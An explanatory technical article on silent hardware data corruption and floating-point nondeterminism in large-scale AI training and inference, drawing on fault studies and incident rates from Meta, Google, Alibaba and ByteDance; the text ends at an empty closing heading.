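# Silent hardware data corruption and numerical nondeterminism in AI training and inference

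## Background: how neural networks compute, and three ways the numbers go wrong

Silent data corruption occurs when hardware produces a wrong result or alters a value without signaling an error. Numerical nondeterminism occurs when sound hardware gives slightly different answers to the same calculation because the order of the steps changes, which matters because computers round after nearly every arithmetic step. Both affect artificial intelligence more than most software, since neural networks consist almost entirely of rounded arithmetic, which developers run on thousands of chips for months at a time. Engineers easily confuse both with a third problem, mistakes in numerical software, which causes similar symptoms.

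### What inference and training compute

A neural network passes a list of numbers through many layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts, and most of a chip's time goes into these matrix multiplications. To produce one entry of the output, the chip takes a row of one matrix and a column of the other, multiplies them pair by pair, and adds up the products:

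C[i,j] = A[i,1]·B[1,j] + A[i,2]·B[2,j] + … + A[i,n]·B[n,j]

In a large model, n is in the thousands, so each output entry is a sum of thousands of terms. These models run mostly on graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). A *kernel* is a program that performs one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on these chips.

*Inference* means running a trained model. A language model handles text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and produces one token at a time. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes the arithmetic for a single token. The model's layers turn the existing text into a vector for the last position. The model multiplies this vector by an output matrix with one row for every token in its vocabulary, which gives each token i a raw score zᵢ. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, pᵢ = exp(zᵢ)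 / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)), where the vocabulary size K is typically in the tens or hundreds of thousands. A decoder then picks a token, either by drawing at random according to the probabilities or by always taking the most probable one, which is called *greedy decoding* or temperature zero. The new token is added to the text, and the process repeats.

Greedy decoding involves no random draw, but a tiny numerical change can still alter its output when two candidate tokens are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows two answers to the same question diverging at one word. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so the decoder chose a different word, and every later token depended on that choice.

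Training runs the same forward calculation, then measures how far the output is from the right answer with a single number, the *loss*. For a language model, the loss is large when the model gave the true next token a low probability. A backward pass, also mostly matrix multiplication, then computes a *gradient* g for every weight w, which is the rate at which the loss would change if w changed. The simplest update rule moves each weight slightly against its gradient, w ← w − η·g, where η is a small step size. A training run repeats this whole process many times.

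One chip cannot train a large model fast enough. Meta's Llama 3, with 405 billion weights, used up to 16,000 of NVIDIA's H100 GPUs, according to *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026). In *data parallelism*, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and works on a different slice of the data. After the backward pass, an *all-reduce* adds up the gradients from all N copies and returns the total to each, so every copy applies the same average, (g₁ + … + g_N)/N. One chip's wrong gradient therefore enters every copy. The system periodically saves a *checkpoint*, a copy of the training state. After a crash, engineers resume from the last checkpoint and lose only the work done since then. A silent error doesn't stop the run, and *LLM-PRISM* (2026) describes how the corrupted state then alters the steps that follow. Later checkpoints may also contain the corrupted state.

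### How a chip stores a number

Computers hold these quantities as *floating-point* numbers, a binary form of scientific notation. Each number has a sign bit, some exponent bits that set its scale, and some fraction bits (also called the mantissa) that hold its digits. For ordinary values in float32 and bfloat16,

value = (−1)^sign × 1.fraction × 2^(exponent − 127)

while float16 subtracts 15 instead of 127. The leading 1 takes up no storage, so a format with seven fraction bits carries eight significant bits. The ranges below come from the numerical analyst Nicholas Higham's *What Is Bfloat16 Arithmetic?*, and the gaps follow from the number of fraction bits.

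| Format | Sign | Exponent | Fraction | Gap between 1 and the next number | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| float32 | 1 bit | 8 bits | 23 bits | about 0.00000012 | 3.40 × 10³⁸ |
| float16 | 1 bit | 5 bits | 10 bits | about 0.00098 | 6.55 × 10⁴ |
| bfloat16 | 1 bit | 8 bits | 7 bits | about 0.0078 | 3.39 × 10³⁸ |

The harm a bit flip can do depends on the bit's position. Bfloat16 stores 1.0 as sign 0, exponent 01111111, fraction 0000000. Flipping the last fraction bit turns 1.0 into about 1.0078, while flipping the top exponent bit turns it into infinity.

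Google designed bfloat16 for its TPUs, giving up precision to keep range. Wang and Kanwar (2019), in *BFloat16*, explain that a multiplier's silicon area grows with the square of the mantissa width, so a bfloat16 multiplier is about half the size of a float16 one and an eighth the size of a float32 one. They also report that, in Google's experience, neural networks are far more sensitive to the size of the exponent than to that of the mantissa. Researchers at Intel and Facebook tested the format more broadly in *A Study of BFLOAT16 for Deep Learning Training* (2019). They emulated it on image, speech, language and recommendation models, and matched the quality of float32 in the same number of iterations without retuning. But two runs that produce equally accurate models can still differ in almost every bit, which is a problem for anyone who wants to compare runs exactly.

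### Why the order of addition matters

The gap between neighbouring numbers widens as the numbers grow. Between 256 and 512, neighbouring bfloat16 values lie 2 apart: 256, 258, 260 and so on. The number 257 is 100000001 in binary, which needs nine significant bits, and bfloat16 has eight. It falls exactly halfway between 256 and 258. The usual tie rule, *round to nearest even*, which Google Cloud's *Improve your model's performance with bfloat16* gives for conversions on TPUs, picks the neighbour whose last fraction bit is 0, and that is 256. So in bfloat16 arithmetic:

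- (256 + 1) + 1 = 256 + 1 = 256
- 256 + (1 + 1) = 256 + 2 = 258

Floating-point addition is not *associative*, meaning that the total can depend on how the terms are grouped. Adding small terms one at a time to a large number can lose them to rounding, while adding them to each other first can preserve them. Higham gives the example of the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit. Added from left to right in bfloat16, it stops growing at 5.0625 after 65 terms, because each further term is too small to move the total to the next representable number. In float32 the sum stops at 15.404, after about two million terms.

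Hardware designers reduce the problem by multiplying in a short format and adding in a longer one. Wang and Kanwar write that TPUs multiply in bfloat16 and accumulate in float32. *Numerical accuracy* (2026), from the documentation of the machine-learning library PyTorch, describes the same practice on GPUs, but adds that some newer architectures round a few intermediate totals to 16 bits for speed, and that PyTorch allows this for bfloat16 by default. Wider accumulation makes disagreements rarer and smaller but does not eliminate them, because float32 also has limited precision. At 16,777,216 its neighbouring values are also 2 apart, so the example above recurs there. Yuan and colleagues show both behaviours with small numbers. Adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 in two orders gives identical results in float32 and different ones in bfloat16, while adding 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2 in two orders gives different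 last bits in both formats.

The order in which a computer adds numbers can change the total. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines, gives an example with eight numbers that cancel to exactly zero. Adding them in 10,000 random orders produced 102 different totals, all within about 10⁻¹⁶ of zero and so accurate by ordinary standards.

### Deterministic, bitwise identical, batch-invariant

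Two results are *bitwise identical* if they match in every bit. In a post on its CUDA software libraries, NVIDIA calls a computation *deterministic* if multiple runs on the same input give bitwise identical results. Whether a sum is deterministic depends on how the kernel organises it. If each processor core adds its share to a common total as soon as it finishes, the order of addition changes from run to run, and the result may change too. If the kernel combines the partial sums in a fixed tree, the order stays the same, and repeated runs on one GPU agree exactly. A different GPU model may use a different tree. PyTorch does not guarantee identical results across its own releases, across platforms, or between a CPU and a GPU.

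A kernel that processes several inputs together, as a *batch*, is *batch-invariant* if each input gets the same output whatever else is in the batch. A deterministic kernel may not be batch-invariant. Suppose a kernel sums rows of numbers in bfloat16. When it has many rows to handle, it adds each one from left to right, so the row 256, 1, 1 always sums to 256. When it has only that row, it splits the sum between two cores, giving 256 to one and 1 + 1 to the other, and always returns 258.

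With real GPU kernels, the result for one row can depend on how many rows are computed with it. Thinking Machines multiplied a matrix of 2,048 rows by a second matrix on a GPU, then multiplied the first row alone by that second matrix. The two results for that row differed by as much as 1,669.25, and rerunning the script reproduced the same difference. The inputs ran evenly from −1,000 to 1,000, which produces very large partial sums and therefore coarse rounding, so the figure is a poor guide to the size of the effect in a working model. The effect reaches users because servers group incoming requests into batches whose size varies with traffic.

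### Three causes and the comparisons that expose them

A number in an AI system can be unexpected for three unrelated reasons, and each needs a different comparison to identify. A hardware fault makes one machine compute wrong results while its neighbours compute correctly. Order-dependent rounding makes correctly working machines produce different results. A numerical software bug makes every machine wrong in the same way.

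| Cause | Repeat on the same machine | Run on another healthy machine | Run an independent implementation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware fault | Same wrong answer, or one that comes and goes | **Differs** | Differs |
| Order-dependent rounding | **Differs when the order or the batch changes** | May differ slightly | Usually differs slightly |
| Software bug | Same wrong answer | Same wrong answer | **Differs by more than rounding explains** |

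An example from the PyTorch documentation shows why the last column matters. The length of the vector (10²⁰, 10²⁰) is about 1.41 × 10²⁰, well within the range of float32, but PyTorch's float32 routine returns infinity because the squares of the entries, 10⁴⁰, exceed the largest float32 value. PyTorch documents this limitation, so it isn't a bug, but it looks like one because the routine returns infinity again when it is rerun or moved to another machine of the same kind. Computing the length in a 64-bit format gives the right answer and exposes the problem.

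Checking a suspect GPU against a healthy one works only if healthy GPUs agree bit for bit, and training software does not ensure this by default. PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026) lists several fast kernels for attention, the operation that lets a language model relate each token to earlier ones. The backward pass of these kernels is nondeterministic unless the user changes a setting. All-reduce can also vary if the order of its additions is not fixed. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of defective GPUs at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, reports that such variation makes hardware corruption indistinguishable from normal noise. The researchers therefore fix the order of operations before comparing results.

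The reference machine must also be of the same type. AMD's MI300 chips round down when they accumulate in a reduced-precision mode called TF32, while NVIDIA's chips round to nearest, so a healthy MI300 shows a small negative bias relative to a healthy NVIDIA GPU.

PyTorch's attention kernels add numbers in different orders, so their results differ in the last bits even when all of them are correct. An engineer comparing two independent implementations therefore has to allow some tolerance, and the comparison will miss any bug whose errors fall within it.

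Zheng and colleagues found that when training crashes strangely or the loss suddenly jumps, developers first suspect the training code or an unstable model, and often spend days or weeks investigating these causes. They usually identify a hardware fault only after ruling out every software explanation.

### What error-correcting codes protect

Data-centre chips defend against flipped bits chiefly with *error-correcting codes* (ECC). These build on the parity bit, which records whether a group of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. If one bit flips, the parity bit no longer matches the group. With several parity bits covering overlapping groups, the pattern of mismatches identifies the flipped bit, and the memory can flip it back. The standard scheme corrects any single flipped bit in a protected block and detects any two. Links between chips apply a similar idea to data in transit.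 The sender attaches check bits, and the receiver recomputes them to detect errors.

*The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* classifies the outcomes of a hardware fault using a scheme from the Open Compute Project, an industry body for data-centre hardware. A fault may be benign and leave the program's output unchanged. Protections may correct the fault, or they may detect it but be unable to repair it, which engineers call a detected unrecoverable error. The fault may also go undetected and corrupt the output, which is silent data corruption.

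Cui and colleagues (2025) reproduce the log of a detected but unrecoverable error. The hardware reported a double-bit memory error on an H100 GPU in November 2024, and the user's job ended with an error eleven seconds later. The machine did not return to service for about 19 hours, but nobody could mistake the failed job's output for a good result. Since the Ampere generation, NVIDIA GPUs have had ways to contain such memory errors and remap bad rows.

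Memory protected by error-correcting codes can still corrupt data silently. Three or more bit flips in one block can look like a single flip, so the code changes the wrong bit and treats the error as corrected. *Characterizing and Mitigating Soft Errors in GPU DRAM* describes how NVIDIA researchers exposed GPU memory to neutron beams, and it proposes stronger codes that cut the risk of silent corruption by up to five orders of magnitude compared with the standard scheme.

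The larger gap is in arithmetic. A code protects a value only from when the hardware computes the check bits until it verifies them. If a faulty multiplier returns 6.5 for 2 × 3, the chip computes valid check bits for 6.5 and stores it, and every later check passes. ECC can show that a value has not changed since the chip wrote it, but not that the value was correct. Zheng and colleagues found this pattern in the ByteDance cases, where ECC covered both CPU and GPU memory and the errors came from bit flips in the GPUs' computing logic.

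## How a chip computes a wrong answer without raising an alarm

In 2021 engineers at Meta described a server processor that computed 1.1 to the power 53 as 0, when the correct answer is about 156. According to Meta's *Mitigating the effects of silent data corruption at scale* (2021), the fault was found because a database had missing rows. Meta compresses files that nobody is reading and unpacks them on request. Before unpacking a file, the program computes its size and skips it if the size is zero. The faulty processor returned zero for some files that had contents, so the program skipped them without reporting an error, leaving the database that relied on them incomplete.

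The failures came and went, which made them hard to trace. The engineers first reduced the problem from a query running across many machines to a program running on one. That program split its work among many threads. When they restricted it to a single thread, certain inputs failed every time on one core, number 59 (a core is one of a processor's independent computing units). The core gave the right answer for 1.1 to the power 52. Other inputs produced errors of very different sizes on the same machine:

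| Calculation, whole-number part | Correct answer | Answer from the defective machine |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 to the power 52 | 142 | 142 |
| 1.1 to the power 53 | 156 | 0 |
| 1.1 to the power 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.1 to the power 107 | 26,854 | 32,809 |
| 1.1 to the power −3 | 0 | 1 |

Meta's engineers then added the failing calculation to their regular hardware checks, which flagged more machines.

### Defects, wear and operating conditions

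Before selling chips, manufacturers test them by loading chosen bit patterns directly into the circuits and running sample programs, at set voltages, clock frequencies and temperatures. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) uses the term *test escape* for a chip that passes despite a manufacturing defect. Its data come from Google and show far more escapes than the industry's targets allow. One reason is that chip makers often consider more than several minutes of testing per chip impractical, while a long test with realistic programs can take hours.

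A defective circuit can give the right answer most of the time if the defect slows a signal instead of blocking it. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* cites work by Intel, Auburn University and the University of Athens that identified marginal timing as the major source of silent corruption in CPUs. Signals travel through a chain of logic gates between clock ticks, and at each tick the chip stores whatever has arrived. If a poor connection delays a signal past the tick, the chip stores the wrong bit and keeps running. A specialist quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Silent Data Errors Still Slipping Through The Cracks* says that a small delay does no harm on a short path but may cause a malfunction on a long one.

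The length of the path depends partly on the inputs. Adding 1 to the binary number 0100 changes one digit, but adding 1 to 0111 changes all four, giving 1000, because a carry has to travel through every position. Real adders have shortcuts for carries, but some inputs still take longer than others, so a delay can make one calculation wrong and leave a very similar one correct.

Operating conditions can affect whether a defective chip makes an error because they change its timing. A higher clock frequency leaves less time between ticks, a lower voltage slows the transistors, and temperature also changes their speed. Mitra and colleagues note that a defective chip may therefore corrupt a program on one run and execute it correctly on the next. Meta reported in 2025 that silent faults also depend on a device's age, and that a device may fail its checks only after months of use.

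Chips slow down as they age, so manufacturers leave a safety margin between the speed a circuit can reach and the speed at which it runs. Semiconductor Engineering quotes industry concerns that tests may miss a defect or that the margin may be too small for a lifetime of use. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption With Different Training Characteristics*, from Amazon, describes how ageing and latent defects cause machines that were healthy at the start of a long training job to begin corrupting data.

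Chips without defects can also make an occasional error. Cosmic rays produce particles that can deposit charge in silicon and flip a bit. The chip is undamaged, and repeating the calculation gives the right answer. Meta estimates that silent corruption in modern devices, which it often traces to silicon defects, occurs at roughly a thousand times the historical rate of these bit flips.

Engineers seldom learn exactly what went wrong inside a defective chip. Google sends fewer than a tenth of its detected defective chips back to the manufacturers for analysis, and picks those that look most worth the effort. The manufacturers' findings, as Mitra and colleagues report them, were:

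| Finding | Share of returned chips |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer could not reproduce a fault | 36% |
| The chip failed tests that it had passed before sale | 29% |
| The original tests had a gap, which the manufacturer has closed | 18% |
| The original tests had a gap, which remains open | 10% |
| The chip suffered damage on its way to the manufacturer | 7% |

The large first group includes both faulty and healthy chips. Manufacturers often cannot run a customer's full programs in their own laboratories, so they may never recreate the conditions that caused the error. When a machine with several chips fails, Google may return all of them, including good ones. Google also chooses which chips to send, so the table is a poor guide to how common each cause is across its fleet.

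### When ByteDance's GPUs began to fail

GPUs fail in similar ways. Zheng and colleagues examined 23 GPUs from ByteDance's clusters after confirming that each one corrupted data. Ten had failed numerical checks in offline stress tests, and the other 13 had disrupted training jobs.

A quarter of the faults appeared during *burn-in*, a period of heavy testing before a machine enters service. Another quarter appeared within two months of deployment, 10% within six months, and 40% at around one year. Once a GPU started to make errors, its error rate usually rose. The vendor's analysis attributed this to repeated heavy computation, which stresses the circuits electrically and gradually changes their resistance until the arithmetic produces wrong results. Zheng and colleagues conclude that accumulated wear, rather than manufacturing defects, causes the faults.

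Mitra and colleagues interpret similar failures at Google differently. They class these as early-life failures, in which a manufacturing defect too small to cause errors at first gets worse in use. They do not blame end-of-life ageing, because the chips usually fail much earlier than their expected lifetimes.

Both accounts may describe the same process, since a weak connection that deteriorates under electrical stress is both a manufacturing defect and a case of wear. The rising error rates at ByteDance are good evidence of deterioration. The dates are weaker evidence, because they record when a fault was first detected, not when the damage began. A GPU that makes errors only on unusual inputs could leave the factory defective and go undetected for a year.

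### Which calculations fail

ByteDance's researchers recorded the kernel in which each GPU's first error appeared. The percentages they published correspond to these counts:

| Kernel | GPUs |
|---|---|
| General matrix multiplication | 4 |
| InplaceMoE, for mixture-of-experts layers, which send each token to a few of many sub-networks | 4 |
| FlashAttention, a fast kernel for attention | 3 |
| RMSNorm, which rescales a list of numbers | 2 |
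| Scatter, which copies numbers to listed positions | 2 |
| Mean, which averages numbers | 2 |
| Three other kernels | 2 each |

Matrix multiplication and attention take up most of the computing time in training, so they have the most opportunities to reveal a fault. The counts of first failures therefore do not show that the circuits for these operations are unusually fragile. Checking only matrix multiplication would leave gaps, since six of the 23 GPUs first failed in RMSNorm, Scatter or Mean.

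A GPU has separate circuits for different number formats. Its general-purpose units, which NVIDIA calls CUDA cores, handle float32 and the 64-bit format float64. Its *tensor cores* perform matrix multiplications in shorter formats. Zheng and colleagues ran matrix multiplications in six formats on the four GPUs whose faults had appeared in that operation:

| GPU | float32 | float64 | bfloat16 | float16 | TF32 | 8-bit integer |
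|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **wrong** | correct | correct | correct | correct | correct |
| 2 | **wrong** | **wrong** | correct | correct | **wrong** | **wrong** |
| 3 | correct | **wrong** | correct | correct | correct | correct |
| 4 | **wrong** | **wrong** | correct | correct | **wrong** | **wrong** |

All four GPUs computed correctly in bfloat16 and float16. The researchers suggest that circuits for longer formats fail more often because they are larger and contain more transistors that can break. Four GPUs are too few to show that 16-bit matrix multiplication is immune, and ByteDance has documented a GPU, described below, that fails on bfloat16 inputs.

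Errors also depend on the values being multiplied. In another experiment, the team repeated a matrix multiplication on three defective GPUs with inputs from different ranges between about −10 and 10, and counted any differing bit as an error. In float32, two of the GPUs made errors in every range and the third only in some ranges. In float64, one GPU was wrong every time and took 50 times as long as normal, while another was wrong in less than 1% of cases. On one GPU, the average float32 error stayed below 0.001, which later steps can easily absorb, but on another it was on the order of ten thousand.

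Most of these faults are hard to reproduce. When the researchers replayed the training workload that had first raised suspicion, some GPUs produced a wrong result every time, while others did so as rarely as once in 100 million replays.

Zheng and colleagues compared defective GPUs with healthy ones running the same work and found no difference in machine-check exceptions (the processor's own error reports), performance counters or status registers. Clock frequencies and temperatures looked normal, and the number of memory errors that ECC recorded was unrelated to the number of wrong results. An operator can therefore find such a GPU only by checking its results.

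### Eight faulty machines, one bad matrix unit

A second ByteDance team, working with Tsinghua University, collected cases by checking results during live training. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the checking system, AEGIS, and eight machines that had corrupted data. All eight had passed strict stress tests before they joined the training cluster. Three had faults in matrix multiplication, three in FlashAttention and one in RMSNorm, and the eighth had a memory error.

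The researchers trained nanoGPT, a small open-source language model, 50 times with identical settings on a GPU with a known fault, and only one run went wrong. They traced the error to a matrix multiplication and repeated that operation about 920,000 times. The correct result was −8.58 × 10²⁰, but the GPU occasionally returned one of three wrong ones: a number near zero, a large number with the opposite sign, or infinity. When they multiplied the inputs by various constants, errors appeared only in certain numerical ranges. A stress test can therefore miss the fault if its inputs fall outside those ranges or if it repeats the multiplication too few times.

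In another machine, Lei and colleagues located the fault within the chip. They compared an output matrix of 768 by 2,048 numbers with the correct one and found errors at regular intervals in both directions, mostly in runs of four neighbouring numbers. This pattern suggested that one component was faulty, because a GPU divides a matrix multiplication among many *execution units*, and a bad unit damages only the parts of the output that it computes. The researchers added an instruction that returns the number of the unit in use, and it returned 94 at every wrong position. Errors occurred only when this unit's matrix core executed an instruction that multiplies bfloat16 blocks and adds the products in float32. The vector cores in the same unit gave correct results for the same inputs. This GPU is a counterexample to any general claim that bfloat16 multiplication is safe.

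### A memory error that ECC missed

The memory fault is harder to reconcile with the other ByteDance study. During training, one GPU saved a float32 number in the forward pass, and a single bit had changed by the time the GPU read it back in the backward pass. The number was stored in high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of memory chips beside the GPU's processor. ECC should have corrected the flip or at least reported it, but no protection triggered. AEGIS caught the error only because the training program computed the same result twice and the two copies differed. Lei and colleagues suggest that ECC may have failed.

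Zheng and colleagues, by contrast, state that memory was not the source of the corruption in the cases they studied. The two findings are compatible because they concern different cases. Memory faults are uncommon in these samples, but they do occur. Since the standard code corrects any single flip in the numbers it protects, either the circuit that applies the code failed, or the bit changed on its way into or out of memory, while the code was not protecting it. The published case includes no test that would distinguish these explanations.

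A GPU can pass diagnostic tests and still be faulty. In one case, the vendor's diagnostic tool reported a memory fault on a GPU that was corrupting data. After the researchers rebooted the machine, the GPU passed every offline test, but a month later it corrupted data again and the tool reported the same fault.

Every hardware incident that AEGIS detected could be reproduced on the same GPU, after anywhere from seconds to days, which points to lasting faults rather than cosmic rays. Lei and colleagues found no corruption from the links between chips, probably because several layers of error checking protect those links. One alarm came from a software bug in which the training framework read invalid input and caused a kernel to write outside its own memory. Comparing two copies of a result shows only whether they differ, so engineers still have to work out whether a chip or a program is responsible.

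### What a broken gate does to a number

Fleet studies can examine only faults that someone has caught. Researchers at NVIDIA and Duke University avoided this limitation in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* by simulating a modern data-centre GPU at the level of individual logic gates. They fixed the signal at one point in the circuit at a time permanently at 0 or 1, called a *stuck-at fault*. Then they ran 63 small test programs and compared the contents of memory with those from a fault-free run. More than three million hours of simulator time produced about 25,000 cases of silent corruption and 28,000 in which the simulated chip hung or detected the error.

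The silent cases contained some 600 million corrupted numbers. The simulation classified them as follows, where *NaN* ("not a number") is the code that floating-point formats reserve for undefined results such as 0 ÷ 0:

| Type of corruption | Share of corrupted numbers |
|---|---|
| Zero in place of the correct value | 50.68% |
| Some other wrong but ordinary value | 48.31% |
| NaN or infinity | 1.01% |

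NaN and infinity are rare because both require every exponent bit to be 1. Numbers from 1 up to 2 need only one bit flip to get there, as the earlier bfloat16 example showed, but 4.0 in float32 needs six. The exponent circuits are also simpler than the fraction circuits, and faults altered exponent bits less often. Programs that check only for NaN and infinity would miss nearly all the corrupted numbers in this simulation.

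Zeros are common because faults in control logic, the circuits that schedule work and direct data, can stop a group of calculations from running, which leaves the output memory holding its initial zeros. A single control fault often corrupted between 20% and 75% of the output of one of the GPU's processing blocks, whereas a fault in an arithmetic unit usually damaged fewer numbers. The 50.68% is therefore a share of damaged numbers, not of faults. It also depends on the test programs, which begin with memory full of zeros. In a training job that reuses memory, a skipped calculation could leave an old result in place, which would look much more plausible than a block of zeros.

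At most 40% of the ordinary wrong values had exactly one flipped bit, whichever hardware unit had the fault. Studies of CPUs at the Chinese company Alibaba, which the paper cites for comparison, found that 72% to 98% were single-bit flips. A flaw deep inside an arithmetic circuit changes an intermediate signal, and later gates spread the change. For example, if the correct sum is 0111 and one faulty wire adds a stray 1, the result is 1000, and all four bits are wrong.

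Within each corrupted number, the lowest bits flipped most often and the exponent bits least. GPUs run threads in groups, of 32 in this model, and corrupted numbers recurred across the output at regular intervals of 2, 4, 8 or 16 positions, depending on the faulty unit and the number format. Lei and colleagues saw similar regularity on a real GPU with the bad matrix unit.

The simulated faults are simpler than real ones. A stuck-at fault is always present, while many of ByteDance's GPUs erred only occasionally. A fixed 0 or 1 also cannot reproduce how a delayed signal can depend on voltage and temperature. Commercial simulators generally do not support more accurate fault models. The researchers argue that this matters little for the pattern of errors, because a wrong signal spreads through the same wiring whatever caused it. That is plausible for the spread within a number, but it does not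 establish how often each type of corruption occurs in service. The simulation also recorded the results of bfloat16 multiplications in float32, the format in which tensor cores add up the products. Rounding the total back to bfloat16 discards the 16 lowest fraction bits, so many flips in those bits would vanish or move the result by only one bfloat16 step.

### Why single-flip experiments can mislead

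Many researchers study hardware errors through *fault injection*, in which software deliberately alters numbers in a running model. A common method flips one randomly chosen bit in a number. In bfloat16, nine of the 16 bits hold the sign or the exponent, where a flip can do the most damage, so a uniformly random flip hits one of them more than half the time. In the gate-level simulation, however, exponent bits were the least affected.

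Tests that flip single bits can overestimate how often an error produces a huge value, NaN or infinity. They can also underestimate how much of a calculation a defect damages, because one fault may corrupt thousands of numbers in a regular pattern and do so again on later steps. A model that recovers from isolated flips may therefore still not tolerate a defective GPU.

*The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* proposes a more realistic procedure. The experimenter divides a kernel's output into blocks that match the observed spacing, then draws the type of corruption for each block from the measured shares for that kernel, number format and hardware unit. For ordinary wrong values, the number and position of the flipped bits also follow the measurements. Flipping a single bit is still a reasonable way to imitate a particle strike on a stored number, or the memory error that Lei and colleagues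 found.

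## How often it happens: processor fleets and large training runs

Operators of large server fleets test their processors and publish the share that are faulty, while developers of large models report how often silent corruption affected a training run. The share of faulty processors does not give the number of errors, because faulty processors produce errors at very different rates.

### Faulty processors in server fleets

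*Cores that don't count* (Govindaraju and colleagues at Google, 2021) calls processor cores that develop occasional computing errors "mercurial". It describes them as extremely rare, but frequent enough in a large fleet to cause disruption that operators notice. Google gave only an order of magnitude, which *Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) quotes as a few mercurial cores per several thousand machines.

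Wang and colleagues produced a more exact figure for Alibaba's cloud business. Over 32 months they tested more than a million processors from one manufacturer in 28 data centres, using 633 test programs that imitate cloud workloads. They found 3.61 faulty processors per 10,000, or about one in 2,800, and the manufacturer confirmed the faults. The rate at each stage of testing was:

| When Alibaba tested the processor | Faulty processors per 10,000 |
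|---|---|
| After delivery from the factory | 0.776 |
| After delivery to the data centre | 0.180 |
| After installing system software, before service | 2.306 |
| During service | 0.348 |

Testing before service caught about 90% of the faulty processors. Most of those it caught had passed the first two rounds of tests. Each round of tests on machines in service takes months to cover the whole fleet, and a faulty chip can corrupt data in the meantime.

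The true rate is probably higher, because Wang and colleagues also found faults that their test programs could not detect. Corruption can also be mistaken for another kind of problem. One storage application kept reporting that users' data was damaged. After weeks of debugging, Alibaba's engineers found that a processor was intermittently miscalculating the checksum, a short summary value that the application used to verify the data.

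The nine processor designs in the study had fault rates from 0.082 to 9.29 per 10,000 processors, and newer designs did not have lower rates than older ones. Because rates varied about a hundredfold among CPUs from one manufacturer, a CPU rate is a poor guide to GPU rates, and the rate for one generation of GPU may not hold for the next.

In 2025 Meta estimated the rate of silent corruption at about one fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for soft errors, which are bit flips caused by particle strikes. Meta did not say how many devices it had tested, for how long, or whether it had already removed chips that failed early checks. The estimate is close to the rough figures for CPUs. Wang and colleagues quote an earlier Meta statement of hundreds of faulty processors in hundreds of thousands of machines. Alibaba's rate is about a third as high, but it is per processor,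 and a server often contains two.

An earlier Meta paper, *Detecting silent data corruptions in the wild* (2022), describes the lower of Meta's two numbers, one in a million, as the rate that researchers had assumed when they modelled soft errors in fault-injection studies. The thousandfold gap is therefore not a measured increase. The two numbers also refer to different kinds of fault. Soft errors are transient, so their rate means little without a period of time, whereas a defect usually stays with its chip.

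Manufacturers aim for no more than 100 defective parts per million in commercial chips, according to the blog Computer Architecture Today. The rate is 361 per million in Alibaba's fleet and about 1,000 per million in Meta's, or roughly four and ten times that target.

### Interruptions at Meta and Google

*LLM-PRISM* reports that Meta attributed six unplanned interruptions to silent corruption during 54 days of training Llama 3 on about 16,000 GPUs, an average of one every nine days. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* attributes 1.4% of unexpected interruptions to the same cause, which implies a little over 400 interruptions in total.

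Google expected silent data corruption to affect the training of Gemini 1.0 every week or two. This matches Meta's experience with Llama 3, but it is an expectation rather than a count of incidents, and Google did not publish the number of TPUs it used. If the TPUs corrupted data at the same rate as Meta's GPUs, one incident every one to two weeks would imply a run on roughly 10,000 to 21,000 chips.

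*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) breaks down the interruptions to a recurring Meta training job on about 32,000 GPUs. It attributes 37 of them, or 5.5%, to "Numerics/Silent Data Corruption". The category includes runs that stopped because a calculation produced NaN, which can result from a software bug or unstable training as well as from hardware. However, Meta's engineers traced all 37 to seven servers, and a bug in the training program would not normally be confined to seven machines among thousands. Faulty hardware probably caused most of them.

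Engineers often had to investigate numerical problems by hand, which took several hours to several days, while automated tools dealt with many of the other failures. In one case, engineers traced the corruption to 32 consecutive weights out of two trillion.

The share of interruptions attributed to numerical problems rose from 1.4% to 5.5% between the two Meta jobs, but this overstates any increase in corruption. Other failures had become rarer, partly because Meta had fixed specific GPU faults and isolated malfunctioning GPUs, so numerical problems made up a larger share of what remained. Salpekar and colleagues report 2.3 interruptions of all kinds per 1,000 servers per day for the later job. If each server held eight GPUs, as is common, the job had about 4,000 servers and nine interruptions a day, or one per 83,000 GPU-hours, compared with about one per 48,000 for Llama 3. On that estimate,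 the rate of numerical interruptions per GPU-hour a little more than doubled, while their share almost quadrupled.

### Incidents detected at ByteDance

ByteDance's AEGIS system identified 18 incidents on 13 GPUs during 35 million GPU-hours of live training, equivalent to 10,000 GPUs running for nearly five months. Only three caused a visible failure, such as a loss that turned into NaN. Without AEGIS, the other 15 would probably have continued unnoticed.

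Lei and colleagues recorded 13 incidents in the first half of the deployment and five in the second. They attribute the decline to the removal of faulty GPUs as AEGIS found them, which fits the evidence that these faults are permanent. But with only 18 incidents, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in ten if the underlying rate were constant and the incidents were independent.

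The count of 13 faulty GPUs is a minimum. To save time, AEGIS checked only a sample of some calculations, and other tests later found one more faulty GPU, whose errors occurred in a part of the model that AEGIS did not monitor. AEGIS also issues warnings for unusual results that it cannot confirm as errors. One GPU triggered six warnings in a month, but offline diagnostics never reproduced a fault.

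### What the rates imply for 100,000 GPUs

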